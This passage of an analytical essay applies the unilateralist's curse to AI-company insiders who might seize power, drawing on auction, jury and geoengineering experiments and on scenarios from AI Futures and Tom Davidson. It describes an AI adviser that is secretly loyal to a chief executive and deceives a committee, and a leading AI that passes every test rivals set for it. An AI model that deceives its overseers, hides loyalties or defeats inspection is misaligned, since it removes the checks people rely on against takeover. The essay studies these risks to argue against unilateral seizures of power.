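Both parts follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The square roots keep the typical error the same size as ρ changes, so nobody becomes a better or worse judge. The table shows the chance that at least one person acts when the step's value is −1.

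| People who can each act alone | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41.4% | 25.8% | 15.9% |
| 12 | 87.4% | 57.1% | 30.8% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65.4% | 33.5% | 15.9% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, especially in large groups. If insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a group of five is about as likely to include someone who acts rashly as a group of three with independent errors, and a group of twenty about as likely as one of six. The objection that the curse is overstated for a close-knit company is therefore partly right.

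But the same overlap makes the insiders' agreement worth less. If N people average their estimates, the variance of the average's error (the square of its typical size) is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

The variance of the average judgment is 0.2 for five independent people and 0.6 for five people with a correlation of 0.5. The correlated group's average is therefore less accurate than that of two independent judges, which has a variance of 0.5. Adding more colleagues would not help much, because the variance can never fall below the correlation, ρ. Five like-minded insiders are thus about as likely as three independent people to include someone rash, but their combined judgment is a less accurate check on him than that of two independent people.

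Suppose an insider starts out believing that taking control is probably harmful, with an average value of −1, and then finds that he and four colleagues all estimate its value at +0.8. If their errors are independent, his best guess should rise to +0.5, which favors taking control. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it should rise only to about +0.13. If all five are making the same error, their estimates are worth no more than one, and his best guess should be −0.1. The five estimates are identical in all three cases, so he cannot tell from them alone which case he is in.

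Correlation between voters also makes majority voting less safe in this model. Five independent people approve the harmful step by majority vote 3.1% of the time, and a correlation of 0.5 raises this to 10.6%. The vote is still much safer than letting any one of the five act. By contrast, in a separate note to the 2013 paper, about Condorcet's theorem, Bostrom and colleagues cite work by Krishna Ladha for the claim that some correlation between voters doesn't harm majority voting.

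AI advisers could make the overlap worse. In the AI Futures scenario, one AI system advises the whole committee. Because it is secretly loyal to the chief executive, it talks the ambitious members out of seizing power by exaggerating the risks. Even an honest system would give everyone who consulted it the same blind spots, and five people who each checked their reasoning with it might mistake this for five independent checks.

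### Those who never sought the power

The people able to act may also be a skewed sample. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to undertake an initiative only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing them. A researcher who thinks that nobody should have the power to take over the world may refuse to help create that power. She then isn't among the people who could act, and an insider who asks around the office won't hear her opinion.

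Suppose that people seek the relevant position only if their early estimate of the step's value is above zero. Those who get the position make a second estimate later, and its error has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in the first. If the step is worth −1, about 39% of them will favour it, compared with 15.9% of people in general. The chance that at least one of five acts is 92% in this group, compared with 58% for five people chosen at random. A majority of the five would approve the step 31% of the time, ten times as often as a majority of the randomly chosen five.

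Staying away can still reduce the risk. If ten people could acquire the power and all of them do, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is 82%. It falls to 48% if those with a low early estimate stay out and their places remain empty. The benefit disappears if keener people fill those places, as a growing company would normally arrange.

These figures assume that people choose their careers by their view of taking control, and hardly anybody does so that directly. Many join AI companies for the science or the salary, and some join because they want to prevent exactly this kind of disaster. The real skew could therefore be much smaller, or could even run the other way in a team that recruits worriers. Still, an insider who finds that most of his peers share his view should ask who would have been in the room if doubters had taken the same jobs. (Positions of power may also attract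 people with worse motives, but that is a separate problem from honest error.)

### One leading project or several

Governments can influence N by deciding whether one organisation or several should build the most advanced AI. Some people favour a single project because it would end the race between companies and could be easier to protect from foreign spies. Another argument, close to Herd's case for fewer hands, is that every additional project is another chance for somebody to build a dangerous AI, so if one such AI would be enough for a catastrophe, there should be as few projects as possible.

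Forethought advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, because a coup is significantly more likely if only one exists. Davidson thinks much of the protection comes from having a second project. Two companies that train their systems separately can examine each other's for secret loyalties, and an army that buys from both could use one system to shut down the other. He told 80,000 Hours that if somebody had corrupted one company's AI, this would be little reason to suspect the other's. But two companies using similar methods may well produce AI that is misaligned in the same way. So rival projects are a better check on a human plotter than on accidentally misaligned AI, and people will tend to prefer different numbers of projects depending on which danger worries them more.

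The two sides are counting different people, since more projects mean more leaders who might try to take control but also more people who might stop them. Suppose that each project has one leader, that taking control is worth −1, and that the leader of a sole project would certainly succeed if he tried. One project then has a 15.9% chance of ending in a harmful seizure of power. With three independent leaders, the chance that at least one tries is 40%, and three projects are safer only if the others can stop about 65% of attempts. With two projects they need to stop about 48%, and with five about 79%. Nobody knows what share of attempts they would actually stop, but it probably depends on how close together the projects are.

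In the AI Futures scenario, the rivals are three to six months behind the leader. They are suspicious and get permission to inspect the leader's AI with their own, but the leader's AI is too capable for them and passes every test. By then the government has already given the rivals' computing power to the leader, on the advice of people the leader's AI had influenced. A country could therefore start with several projects and have only one by the time it mattered. Davidson also warns that using AI to do AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

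Rival companies offer less protection against a head of state. Davidson told AXRP that a few separate companies might be in a weak position if a president demanded AI without safeguards. He thinks a single project designed to guard against coups could be safer than the 2025 arrangements, which put very few limits on companies. Several well-regulated projects, he thinks, would probably be safer still. This view draws support from Armstrong's more general point that courts, politics and markets can work well even though the people in them are biased, because they set opponents against each other.

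How a project makes decisions may matter more than how many projects there are. If the leader of the only project can take control on his own judgment, the harmful step goes ahead 15.9% of the time. If he needs the agreement of two others who understand the whole plan and judge it independently, it goes ahead 0.4% of the time. If all three built their careers at the same company and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it goes ahead 3.4% of the time, more than eight times as often but still far less often than when the leader can act alone.

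## Whether people allow for being the most optimistic

If the leader of the only project needs nobody's agreement, the main safeguard left is his own caution. In the five-person model, most of the curse goes away if everyone allows for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. Economists have tested for decades whether people do this, mostly by watching them bid in auctions and vote in mock juries.

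### Auctions in the laboratory

Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which students bid for jars of coins, or of objects with a stated value, such as paper clips at four cents each. Every jar was worth $8, which the bidders didn't know. They submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder received the jar's value minus his bid. Across 48 auctions in 12 classes, the average guess at a jar's value was $5.13 and the average winning bid was $10.01. Winners lost about $2 on average even though the average guess was almost $3 too low, so a group that leans toward pessimism can still act on one member's overestimate.

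Those bidders got no results until the experiment was over, so they had no chance to learn. Bidders who come back for more auctions do much better. According to *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects*, they avoid the worst of the winner's curse and earn a respectable share of the profits that theory predicts. But many beginners go bankrupt, and those who do are much less likely to return. Some of the improvement may therefore come from careless bidders dropping out rather than from bidders learning to be careful.

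Experience also has limits. EconPort, an online resource on experimental economics, summarises a 2001 study by Cox and colleagues in which the winner's curse was not a serious problem among three to eight experienced bidders but was still significant among twelve. Bidders need to lower their bids more when they have more rivals. Perhaps these bidders had learned to bid somewhat low without understanding why it worked, and so didn't lower their bids enough in the larger group.

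### Oil companies

The most encouraging evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied the US government's auctions of offshore oil and gas leases between 1954 and 1970, looking at wildcat leases, which are for areas where nobody has yet drilled. Each company paid for its own information about how much oil and gas might be there, which was unreliable but about as good as its rivals'. This is very close to the model of the curse, in which several equally good judges make independent errors.

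Because the auctions were decades old, the researchers could compare the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. They also tested whether companies bid less aggressively when they expected more competition, as bidders who understand the winner's curse may do. They concluded that the companies were aware of the curse and that their bidding was largely consistent with equilibrium. The companies seem to have allowed for the curse before writers on oil leases first described it in the 1970s.

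### Juries

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They put volunteers in groups of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and let some groups discuss the case before voting. When conviction needed unanimity, a large fraction of volunteers voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. The theory predicts roughly this of people who consider what it would mean if their vote were decisive. But the groups' verdicts differed markedly from the standard equilibrium prediction, according to Esponda and Vespa (2012) in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*.

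Esponda and Vespa also doubt that the individual votes prove much. If a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, someone who dislikes having the final say may vote to convict just to avoid it. He then votes as the theory predicts without having drawn any conclusion from the other votes.

The same dislike would make an insider hold back, because in his case the decisive choice is to act. It could therefore protect against the curse even if no insider has heard of it. But it would do least to restrain the insiders most likely to attempt a takeover, since anyone seriously thinking of taking over a country is probably comfortable deciding things alone.

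Later jury experiments have had mixed results. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, found that people still voted strategically when nobody had told them how reliable their evidence was. This is relevant to insiders, who aren't told either. But in Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics*, many people who seemed to understand several versions of the jury game largely failed at another. In *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, people behaved quite differently when they voted in turn than when they voted at the same time, although the theory's odd predictions apply in both cases.

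### The case people fail to imagine

To test whether people reason this way, Esponda and Vespa designed a problem that needs almost no arithmetic. A jar holds ten balls, and the volunteer knows how many are red and how many are blue. The experimenters draw one ball without showing it to him. He and two computers each vote for a colour, and he earns $2 if the majority is right. The computers' votes depend on the ball's colour, under a rule he knows. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a fixed probability, such as 50%, and otherwise red.

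The computers can therefore disagree only if the ball is blue. His vote matters only when they disagree, so he should always vote blue, even if eight of the ten balls are red. If the computers' probability is 50%, voting blue then wins 95% of the time and voting red wins 85%.

Most people got this wrong. By round 40 of 45, only 19% of the 60 volunteers who got no feedback had settled on the right vote, compared with 47% of the 58 who saw the result after every round. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), reports a failure rate of between 50% and 80%, depending on feedback. Many of those who failed voted for whichever colour was more common in the jar. Others seemed to copy the colour the computers were more likely to choose.

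Hints hardly helped people vote correctly. As one hint, the experimenters asked volunteers whether their vote could change the majority's choice if the ball was red. Of the 76 people who had been voting wrongly, 62 correctly answered that it couldn't, but only five of the 76 began to vote correctly afterwards.

A full written explanation helped more, raising the share who voted correctly from 28% to 57% among people without feedback and from 52% to 62% among those with it. Immediately after reading it, 75% correctly answered a problem identical to its example, but many then failed when the experimenters swapped the colours. An insider who has read about the unilateralist's curse is in much the same position as these volunteers. He is more likely to allow for it than someone who hasn't, but he may not recognise it in a situation that looks different from the examples.

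Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could make the adjustment, partly because people's ability to calculate is limited. In the jar experiment, most people failed even though there was hardly anything to calculate, which suggests that the difficulty starts before the calculation.

In another version, with 61 volunteers, the computers knew nothing about the ball. The volunteer won if at least one of the three votes matched the ball's colour, and the rules ensured that at least one computer always voted red. Voting blue therefore guaranteed the prize, but 65% of people didn't see this. So the problem isn't only that people fail to respect what others know.

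The most useful result for an insider comes from another 58 volunteers, who saw the computers' votes before casting their own. This time 78% answered correctly when the computers disagreed. Esponda and Vespa then asked the people who had mastered this version how to vote without seeing the computers' choices, and 79% of them got it wrong. Most could not apply what they had learned from actual disagreements to one they had to imagine. The small amount of money at stake is unlikely to be the only reason people failed, since the stakes were just as small when most of them succeeded. Aina, Amelio and Bruett likewise found that people treat hypothetical information as less informative.

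To adjust for being the most optimistic, an insider has to imagine that everyone else has decided against the plan and work out what that would mean. This is harder than responding to actual refusals, so he is more likely to get it right if he can ask some of the others and hear them say no.

### Picturing only the success

People also struggle to keep two outcomes in mind when only one will happen. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, gave online workers a problem about buying a company. In one example, the company is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its current owner, and it is worth 1.5 times that amount to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any price at or above it.

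A buyer who offers 120 always gets the company. He makes 60 if it is the valuable one and loses 90 if it isn't, for an average loss of 15. If he offers 20, he gets the company only if it is the cheap one. He makes 10 in that case and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 5, so he should offer 20.

Half the workers faced this problem, while the other half faced one with two companies, one of each value, and a single price that applied to both. The arithmetic is the same, but nothing is uncertain. Workers counted as successful if they chose the best price in ten rounds, including five with different values that made the higher price correct. Of the 188 people with one uncertain company, 19.5% succeeded, compared with 41.5% of the 183 people with two companies of known value. Allowing for people who enjoy risk hardly changed the difference, and a second sample showed the same pattern.

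The workers also wrote advice for later participants. Those who offered the high price tended to mention the possible gain of 60 and largely ignore the possible loss of 90, according to a review by Niederle and Vespa (2023), *Cognitive Limitations*. An insider planning to take control could easily do the same, picturing in detail the world he would run if the plan worked and giving much less thought to how it might go wrong.

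An insider may fail to allow for being the most optimistic even if he knows his colleagues well enough to predict what they would do. Niederle and Vespa describe a 2010 auction experiment in which Ivanov, Levin and Niederle had people bid against others, and then against a computer that used each person's own earlier bids. Many overbid against the computer by about as much as before, even when they could see their earlier bids on the screen.

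Rewording the question can help a great deal. In a simpler version of the jar problem, about 15% of people voted correctly. Their vote already counted only if the two computers disagreed, but when the experimenters told people this explicitly, the figure rose to 54%, though nearly half still voted wrongly. Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, later traced a range of well-known mistakes, including overbidding in auctions, largely to the same difficulty.

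### When only some people adjust

Any member of a group can act alone, so the group is only as cautious as its least cautious members. The table below applies the success rates from the jar experiment to the five-person model. It assumes that people who understand the problem act only on estimates above 1.13, the best threshold for a group of five, and that everyone else acts on any estimate above zero.

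| Chance that each person adjusts | Where the figure comes from | Chance that at least one of five takes a step of value −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nobody adjusts | 57.8% |
| 19% | Jar problem without feedback | 51% |
| 47% | Jar problem with feedback | 38% |
| 57% | After a written explanation, without feedback | 33% |
| 90% | Invented for comparison | 14% |
| 100% | Everybody adjusts | 8% |

With no feedback, the group is almost as reckless as if nobody had adjusted. Even when nine people in ten adjust, the risk is nearly twice what it would be if they all did. Success in a puzzle about coloured balls is a crude guide to how anyone would treat a decision about power, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. If about half of insiders adjust, more than 90% of those who would take this harmful step come from the other half. Teaching people about the curse is therefore worth doing,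 but the person who acts will probably be someone who didn't learn the lesson.

### From oil leases to taking control

The oil companies are a poor guide to what an insider would do. They bid repeatedly, and when they won a lease they could drill and find out whether they had paid too much. In the jar experiment, feedback more than doubled the share of people who found the right answer. An insider considering taking control has no earlier attempts of his own to learn from.

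Martínez-Marquina and colleagues point out that feedback from gambles can mislead people. Someone who offers 120 for the uncertain company loses on average but makes a large profit half the time, and he may take the profit as proof that he was right. The researchers gave their participants no feedback, partly because an earlier study by Charness and Levin had found that feedback and experience did not get rid of overbidding in a similar problem. A founder whose boldest bets happened to pay off has had similarly misleading feedback, and he may feel that his career has taught him about risk. Founders whose bets failed are less likely to be running AI companies.

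Oil companies also lose their own money when they overpay, so they have a reason to hire people who can value a tract accurately, and companies that overpay often enough go out of business. An insider who misjudges the value of taking control mostly harms other people, and may end up better off himself. Nothing like bankruptcy removes insiders with poor judgment before one of them acts.

Hendricks and colleagues found that bidding was largely consistent with theory. This is reassuring about the market as a whole, but a few companies may still have got it badly wrong. Among insiders, it would take only one person making a similar mistake to lead to an attempt to take control.

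Insiders would also have some advantages over the volunteers. They would have months to think instead of an hour or two, and much more than a couple of dollars would be at stake. Some will have read about the curse. Insiders could also ask experts to argue against them, which nobody in the jar experiment could do. More time and higher stakes might well help an insider who has already noticed that other people's restraint is evidence against acting. It is less clear that they would make him notice it, and he could spend those months imagining success in more detail.

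None of these studies tests a decision like his. In the auctions, people bid for their own profit, and in the votes, no single person could impose an action on a group that opposed it. Experiments on geoengineering come closer in that respect. The studies also tested people, so they don't show how an AI system would advise a leader who asked whether he should take control. A good adviser might point out unprompted that his choice matters only if everyone else has held back, much as the reworded jar problem did. It would be easy enough to test whether current systems do this, but the test would need an unfamiliar problem, because a model may have learned the answers to the published ones from its training data.

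### A closer test

A better experiment would put people in groups of five and give each a private, unreliable estimate of how much good or harm a project would do. Any one of them could launch it. The project would raise or lower the pay of fifty strangers in another room, while the person who launched it would risk nothing. Everybody would decide once, without talking to the others, and learn the result only at the end.

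The organisers could find each person's threshold from a single decision by asking for the lowest estimate at which he would launch, rather than for a yes or no. They would tell some people that only they could launch the project, and others that any of the five could. If the estimates followed the bell curves used in the model, people who wanted the best result for the strangers should name 0 when alone and about 1.13 when one of five. If both groups named roughly the same figure, the people who were one of five would not be allowing for the curse.

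The organisers could then change one thing at a time. They could show some participants the others' actual estimates, which should help a lot if the results from the jar apply here too. In some groups, whoever launched the project could also decide how to divide the strangers' money from then on, to test whether the prospect of power lowers people's thresholds. Other groups could consult an AI adviser before deciding. Ideally, the organisers would recruit employees of AI companies as well as students, since people who choose that work may judge these risks differently.

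An insider who is considering acting alone may also believe that waiting will lead to disaster. The organisers could imitate this by making the strangers lose most of their pay, in most rounds, if nobody launched anything. They could then see whether people still became more cautious on learning that four others had the same choice, though the threat of losing an afternoon's pay is a weak substitute for the threat of the world ending.

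## Whether the one who acts is mistaken or self-serving

The original model treats errors as random, so an overestimate is no more likely than an underestimate. But an insider judging how well the world would do under his own rule is probably biased toward overestimating. He could correctly adjust for being the most optimistic of five people and still overrate a plan that puts him in charge.

To drop it, add a bias b to every estimate, so that each person sees the true value plus b plus a random error. He acts when his random error is bigger than −V* − b, and the chance of that is

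p = 1 − F(−V* − b)

With a bias of 0.5, or half a typical error, a step worth −1 looks on average like one worth −0.5.

| Bias | One person, V* = −1 | Five people, V* = −1 | One person, V* = −3 | Five people, V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 96.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |

Unlike the curse, bias matters even when only one leader can act, so a chief executive who dismisses the curse because N = 1 still has to account for their own bias. A sole leader with a bias of 0.5 is slightly more likely to take the harmful step than a pair of unbiased people who could each act alone (30.9% against 29.2%).

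Bias also weakens the protection against the worst steps. Without bias, hardly anybody mistakes a step worth −3 for a good one. A bias of 0.5 makes that mistake almost five times as likely, and a bias of 1 makes it about seventeen times as likely.

Better evidence helps less when people are biased. In the unbiased model, halving everyone's random errors cut the chance that at least one of five people takes a step worth −1 from 57.8% to 10.9%. If a bias of 0.5 remains after the errors have halved, the chance returns to 57.8%. Bias also weakens the protection from a higher threshold for acting. With errors at their original size, five people who act only on estimates above 1.13 take the harmful step 8% of the time if they are unbiased and about 23% of the time if they have a bias of 0.5. They could offset the bias by raising their threshold to 1.63, but only if they knew how biased they were.

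These values of b are assumed rather than measured. The obvious evidence for a bias is that leaders of several AI laboratories have claimed to be safer than their rivals, but unbiased leaders could make the same claims. If five equally safe developers misjudged their own safety at random, two or three of them would typically still think they were the safest, and people who thought themselves less safe might never have founded a laboratory.

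### What a seizure of power reveals

So far we have assumed that the insider means well, even if he judges badly. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that the person who actually takes control would mean well. He compares a person who uses AI to seize power with an AI system that seizes power for itself, and leans toward thinking that the AI would do less harm. He calls this a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

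He argues in part that people's values are shaped by evolution and ordinary life, which often reward selfishness that people can get away with, whereas developers can watch an AI system closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He concedes that future training may focus much more on getting work done, which would make kind AI systems less likely.

An average person wouldn't seize control, so it would be a mistake to imagine one in charge. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and Davidson thinks those willing to seize power are more likely to have dark-triad traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). He adds that people sometimes do harm out of sadism or revenge, motives he thinks are less likely in an AI.

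To see how strong this inference could be, suppose that 5% of insiders care mainly about themselves, and that 80% of these self-seekers would take control if they could. The other 95% mean well and would take control only by mistake. If taking control is worth −1, 15.9% of the well-meaning insiders would make that mistake, so self-seekers would make up about 21% of those who took control, four times their share among insiders. If the well-meaning insiders also have a bias of 0.5, more of them act, and the self-seekers' share falls to 12%.

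If the step is worth −3, almost nobody who means well would take it, and about 97% of the people who took it would be self-seekers. An outsider can therefore infer little about the motives of someone who seizes power if a reasonable person could have thought the plan good, but a lot if the plan was plainly terrible. The proportions are invented, but the pattern holds whenever self-seekers care less than others about how much harm they do.

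Davidson says that whether someone seizes power depends more on how strongly he feels bound to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's freedom than on what he ultimately wants. This qualifies Davidson's simpler picture, in which he draws a line on a graph of people's values and supposes that anyone below it would seize power. Someone who judges actions only by their results could have admirable goals and still want to take over. Davidson concludes that a takeover by an AI would be strong evidence that it didn't feel bound to cooperate but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

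The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose the 5% of people most willing to override others would seize power if they could, and this willingness has a correlation of 0.3 with having bad goals. Their goals would then be about 0.6 standard deviations worse than average, compared with about 2.1 if the correlation were perfect. Davidson gives no data on the size of this correlation, so even if he is right that people who would seize power tend to have worse goals, it is uncertain how much worse.

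His historical evidence, also brief, is that people in power have done terrible things. Most of those people had to fight or scheme their way up, which favours the ruthless. An insider who could take control with AI, without willing helpers, might need only access and a strong conviction, so the process could select less strongly for ruthlessness. But there would also be no helpers who could refuse to serve someone they thought cruel.

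### Whether secure power improves people

Davidson also suggests that a world leader with dark-triad traits might behave better once his power was secure. People with these traits often treat others badly because they gain something by it, and a leader with astonishing technology and plenty of everything would have less to gain. A stronger claim, made in the argument for leaving powerful AI in few hands, is that secure power would tend to make its holder a better person over time.

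There is a reasonable case for this. Past rulers risked death if they lost power, needed their subjects' labour and taxes, and heard mostly what their advisers thought they wanted to hear. Much of the suffering they caused came from fear, greed or ignorance. A ruler with a loyal and honest superhuman AI would have less of all three, and making everyone else rich would cost him almost nothing.

No ruler has ever been that secure, so history contains no direct test of the claim. This makes the record of bad rulers weaker evidence against the claim than it first appears, but it also means that no examples support it. The claim rests on a guess about how such security would change people.

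The guess also applies mainly to people who exploit others to get what they have. It is much less convincing for people who enjoy cruelty, want revenge or are devoted to a bad idea, since abundance would give them more means to pursue what they want and no reason to stop. If Davidson is right about selection, such people are more common among those who seize power than in the general population.

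An insider taking power would face rivals and fear discovery and punishment until his hold was secure, and those conditions supposedly made past rulers worse. He would also make his most important decisions during this period, including whether to let anyone remove him later.

Security does not by itself correct an honest mistake. A kind ruler could ask his AI whether he was wrong, but he would have to want to know.

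### The free driver

An insider and his colleagues may also disagree because they want different things. One might care most about ending disease quickly and another about people's freedom to govern themselves. They could agree about everything that would happen if he took control and still disagree about whether he should.

Economists have studied this kind of conflict in the case of solar geoengineering, such as the planet-cooling sulphate spray in Armstrong's example. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, puts the cost at around $8 billion a year, little enough that a determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone. Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem, in which everyone hopes that others will pay and too little gets done. Geoengineering is so cheap that the danger is instead that too much gets done, which Weitzman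 calls the free-driver problem.

Let xᵢ be the level of geoengineering that country i prefers, and suppose that each country can add as much as it likes at no cost and none can remove what the others have added. The country that wants most will keep adding until it is satisfied, so the level for the whole world is

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Every other country then gets more cooling than it wants. The unilateralist's curse works the same way, except that the highest estimate decides the outcome instead of the highest preference. If five countries' preferences followed a bell curve, the world would on average get 1.16 standard deviations more cooling than the typical country wanted, the same overshoot as with five honest estimates. But the free driver needn't be mistaken, and may know exactly how its choice affects everyone else.

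Weitzman proposes setting the level of geoengineering by a vote. In his model, each person's loss is λ for every unit above the level they want and 1 − λ for every unit below it. He proves that the total loss is smallest if any increase needs the approval of a share λ of the voters and any decrease needs a share 1 − λ. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that too much geoengineering is three times as bad as too little. An increase would then need a three-quarters majority, while a quarter of the voters could force a reduction.

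Suppose five countries with equal populations want levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. A free driver would impose 10. Under the three-quarters rule, four of the five would approve a rise from 1 to 2, but only three would approve a rise from 2 to 3, so the level would stop at 2. The total loss is 3.5 at level 2 and 22.5 at level 10.

The proof assumes that each unit of excess harms everyone equally, as does each unit of shortfall, so a country facing disaster counts for no more than one facing mild inconvenience. Weitzman accepts that his proposal is almost surely naive, because binding international votes have very few precedents. His rule must also be in place before the free driver acts.

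### Free driving in the laboratory

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested Weitzman's prediction on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, and in the main part of the experiment, groups of six teams played together for 15 rounds. In each round, a team received 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units at 4 tokens each. The instructions never mentioned the climate.

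Two teams wanted the group's total to be 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each team lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the total missed its ideal, and every team knew these figures. The group as a whole would earn the most, 716 tokens, with a total of 6.

The average total was 9.8. The teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of it, and their groups earned 82% of the possible maximum. If those two teams had stopped at 6 and shared the work equally, each would have given up 32 tokens, and the group would have gained 96. The teams could see this from the rules, so a lack of information doesn't explain their choice.

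(The result says little about whether secure power makes people generous. Stopping at 6 would have cost the keenest teams about a quarter of their earnings, whereas a ruler with an extremely capable AI could be generous at almost no cost. They were also students playing for about half a cent a token.)

In half of the groups, teams could also produce negative units to undo what others had done. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the ideal, yet these groups earned only 34% of the maximum. The total was rarely close to its average. It was exactly 6 in 4.4% of cases, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. Even the teams that wanted 10 earned only 23 tokens a round instead of 115. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams avoided extreme moves to prevent an escalation, which made the total hard to predict.

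Letting rivals undo one another's moves therefore isn't a reliable remedy for unilateral action. The teams might have done better if the rules had let them talk to other teams, but insiders plotting in secret wouldn't talk to each other either.

Some of the same researchers then let teams pay each other to hold back. A deal could have benefited both sides, because reducing the total from 10 to 6 would cost the two keenest teams 64 tokens between them, while any two of the other teams would gain 80. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023), the average total was still 9.5 when teams could make almost any offer, statistically indistinguishable from the original 9.8. It fell to 8.2 when teams had to choose from a short menu of offers and the keenest teams could only receive them. Many offers didn't benefit both sides, and teams turned down some that did.

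The groups without payments in that study are the original 2020 groups, so the study doesn't independently confirm that free driving occurs. *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* comes closer. It reports too much geoengineering under every set of rules it tested, though free driving was on average less extreme than the theory predicts. The excess was slightly smaller when the largest single effort, instead of the sum of all efforts, set the level for everyone. That version is more like a seizure of power, in which one successful attempt is enough.

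### Choosing a remedy without knowing the cause

It is hard for an observer to tell bias from self-interest. Suppose that an insider estimates V* without any bias but also expects a private benefit s from being in charge, and acts if his estimate plus s is above zero. The chance that he acts is

1 − F(−V* − s)

This is the formula for bias with s in place of b. If b and s are equal, someone who sincerely overrates his own rule and someone who judges it accurately but wants power will take the same harmful steps equally often. The experiment sketched earlier, in which whoever launches a project may also get to divide other people's money, would show only whether the prospect of power lowers people's thresholds. To learn whether it also changes their beliefs, the experimenters would need to ask participants separately how much good they expected the project to do, and pay them for accurate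 answers.

The cause determines which remedies work. Insiders can cancel most random errors by sharing what they know, but if they all have the same bias, sharing helps only as long as the bias is smaller than the harm. The chances of going ahead with a step worth −1 illustrate this.

| Bias shared by all five | One person decides | Majority vote | All act on the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
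| 0 | 15.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 17.5% | 13.2% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

In the bottom row, consultation makes things worse because averaging removes the random errors that would occasionally have led someone to hold back, but leaves the bias. A faction whose members all expect to share power could be in this position. If the would-be ruler has a bias of 0.5 and the other four have none, acting on the average leads to the harmful step 2.2% of the time.

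When people want different things, sharing information may not narrow their disagreement. The students in Bologna all knew the rules and the payoffs, and the keenest teams still imposed their preference. An insider could exploit this point by arguing that his colleagues' refusal shows only that they have different values, and so gives him no reason to doubt his judgment. He may be right, but he could then no longer claim to be acting for a common good that his colleagues have failed to recognise. He would be imposing contested values on people who had rejected them.

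A vote helps with both problems. It reduces random error, as in the five-person model, and it stops the person with the most extreme wishes from deciding for everyone. If the six teams in Bologna had voted honestly on the total they wanted, a simple majority would have chosen 6, since only two teams wanted more. So an observer can ask for a vote without first finding out whether an insider is mistaken or wants something different, provided the voters don't all share the insider's bias or interest in the outcome.

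Two questions could still help to tell error from self-interest. The first is whether he would support the same plan if an equally able person were in charge. If so, he has probably misjudged the plan and isn't just favouring himself. The second is whether he would stop if someone paid him enough. A person who sincerely believed that the world depended on his acting should refuse, while one who wanted the benefits of power might accept. But a self-seeker can easily give the right answer to a hypothetical question, so the offer would have to be real, and nobody can offer anything worth as much as control of the world.

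## Whose agreement would count

A vote can stop an insider without anyone having to work out his motives, but somebody must first decide who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this question and leave it open. The votes they propose include only the people who could carry out the initiative. In their example, two of three such people think the initiative would do good, so it would pass even though almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it would do harm. They suggest that it might be morally better to ask everyone affected, or wiser to ask everyone competent to judge.

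They warn that a vote among people who are able to act favours enthusiasts, since doubters may have chosen not to gain that ability. The main advantage of such a vote is that the voters are often easy to identify, though it is doubtful that people able to take control would be.

Competence is harder to define, and a strict test can exclude useful evidence. Suppose the three able people are each right 75% of the time. If the step was as likely to be good as bad at the start, two votes in favour and one against make the odds three to one that it is good. Three outsiders who are right only 60% of the time could narrowly overturn that if they judged separately and all objected, because each objection would divide the odds by 1.5.

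Some people who could act may have a weaker claim to vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it might be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others' decisions when it won't give up its own freedom to act. Excluding it from the vote might also encourage nations to accept the outcome.

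Suppose that in the five-person model the project is worth −1, and that one such voter, the fifth nation, goes ahead whenever its own estimate is above zero. The project then happens 17% of the time, compared with 3.1% if all five obey the vote. Excluding the fifth nation from the vote leaves the figure at 17%, because it acts anyway when it favours the project, and when it doesn't, the project needs three of the other four votes whether or not the fifth nation is included. Exclusion may be fairer, but it reduces the risk only if it persuades the fifth nation to accept the result. An insider who consults his colleagues after making up his mind is in much the same position as the fifth nation.

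### From the faction to the public

Suppose five senior people at an AI company agree that they should take control. The board has heard about the plan and is evenly divided. Nobody has told the government, and the public would object if it knew.

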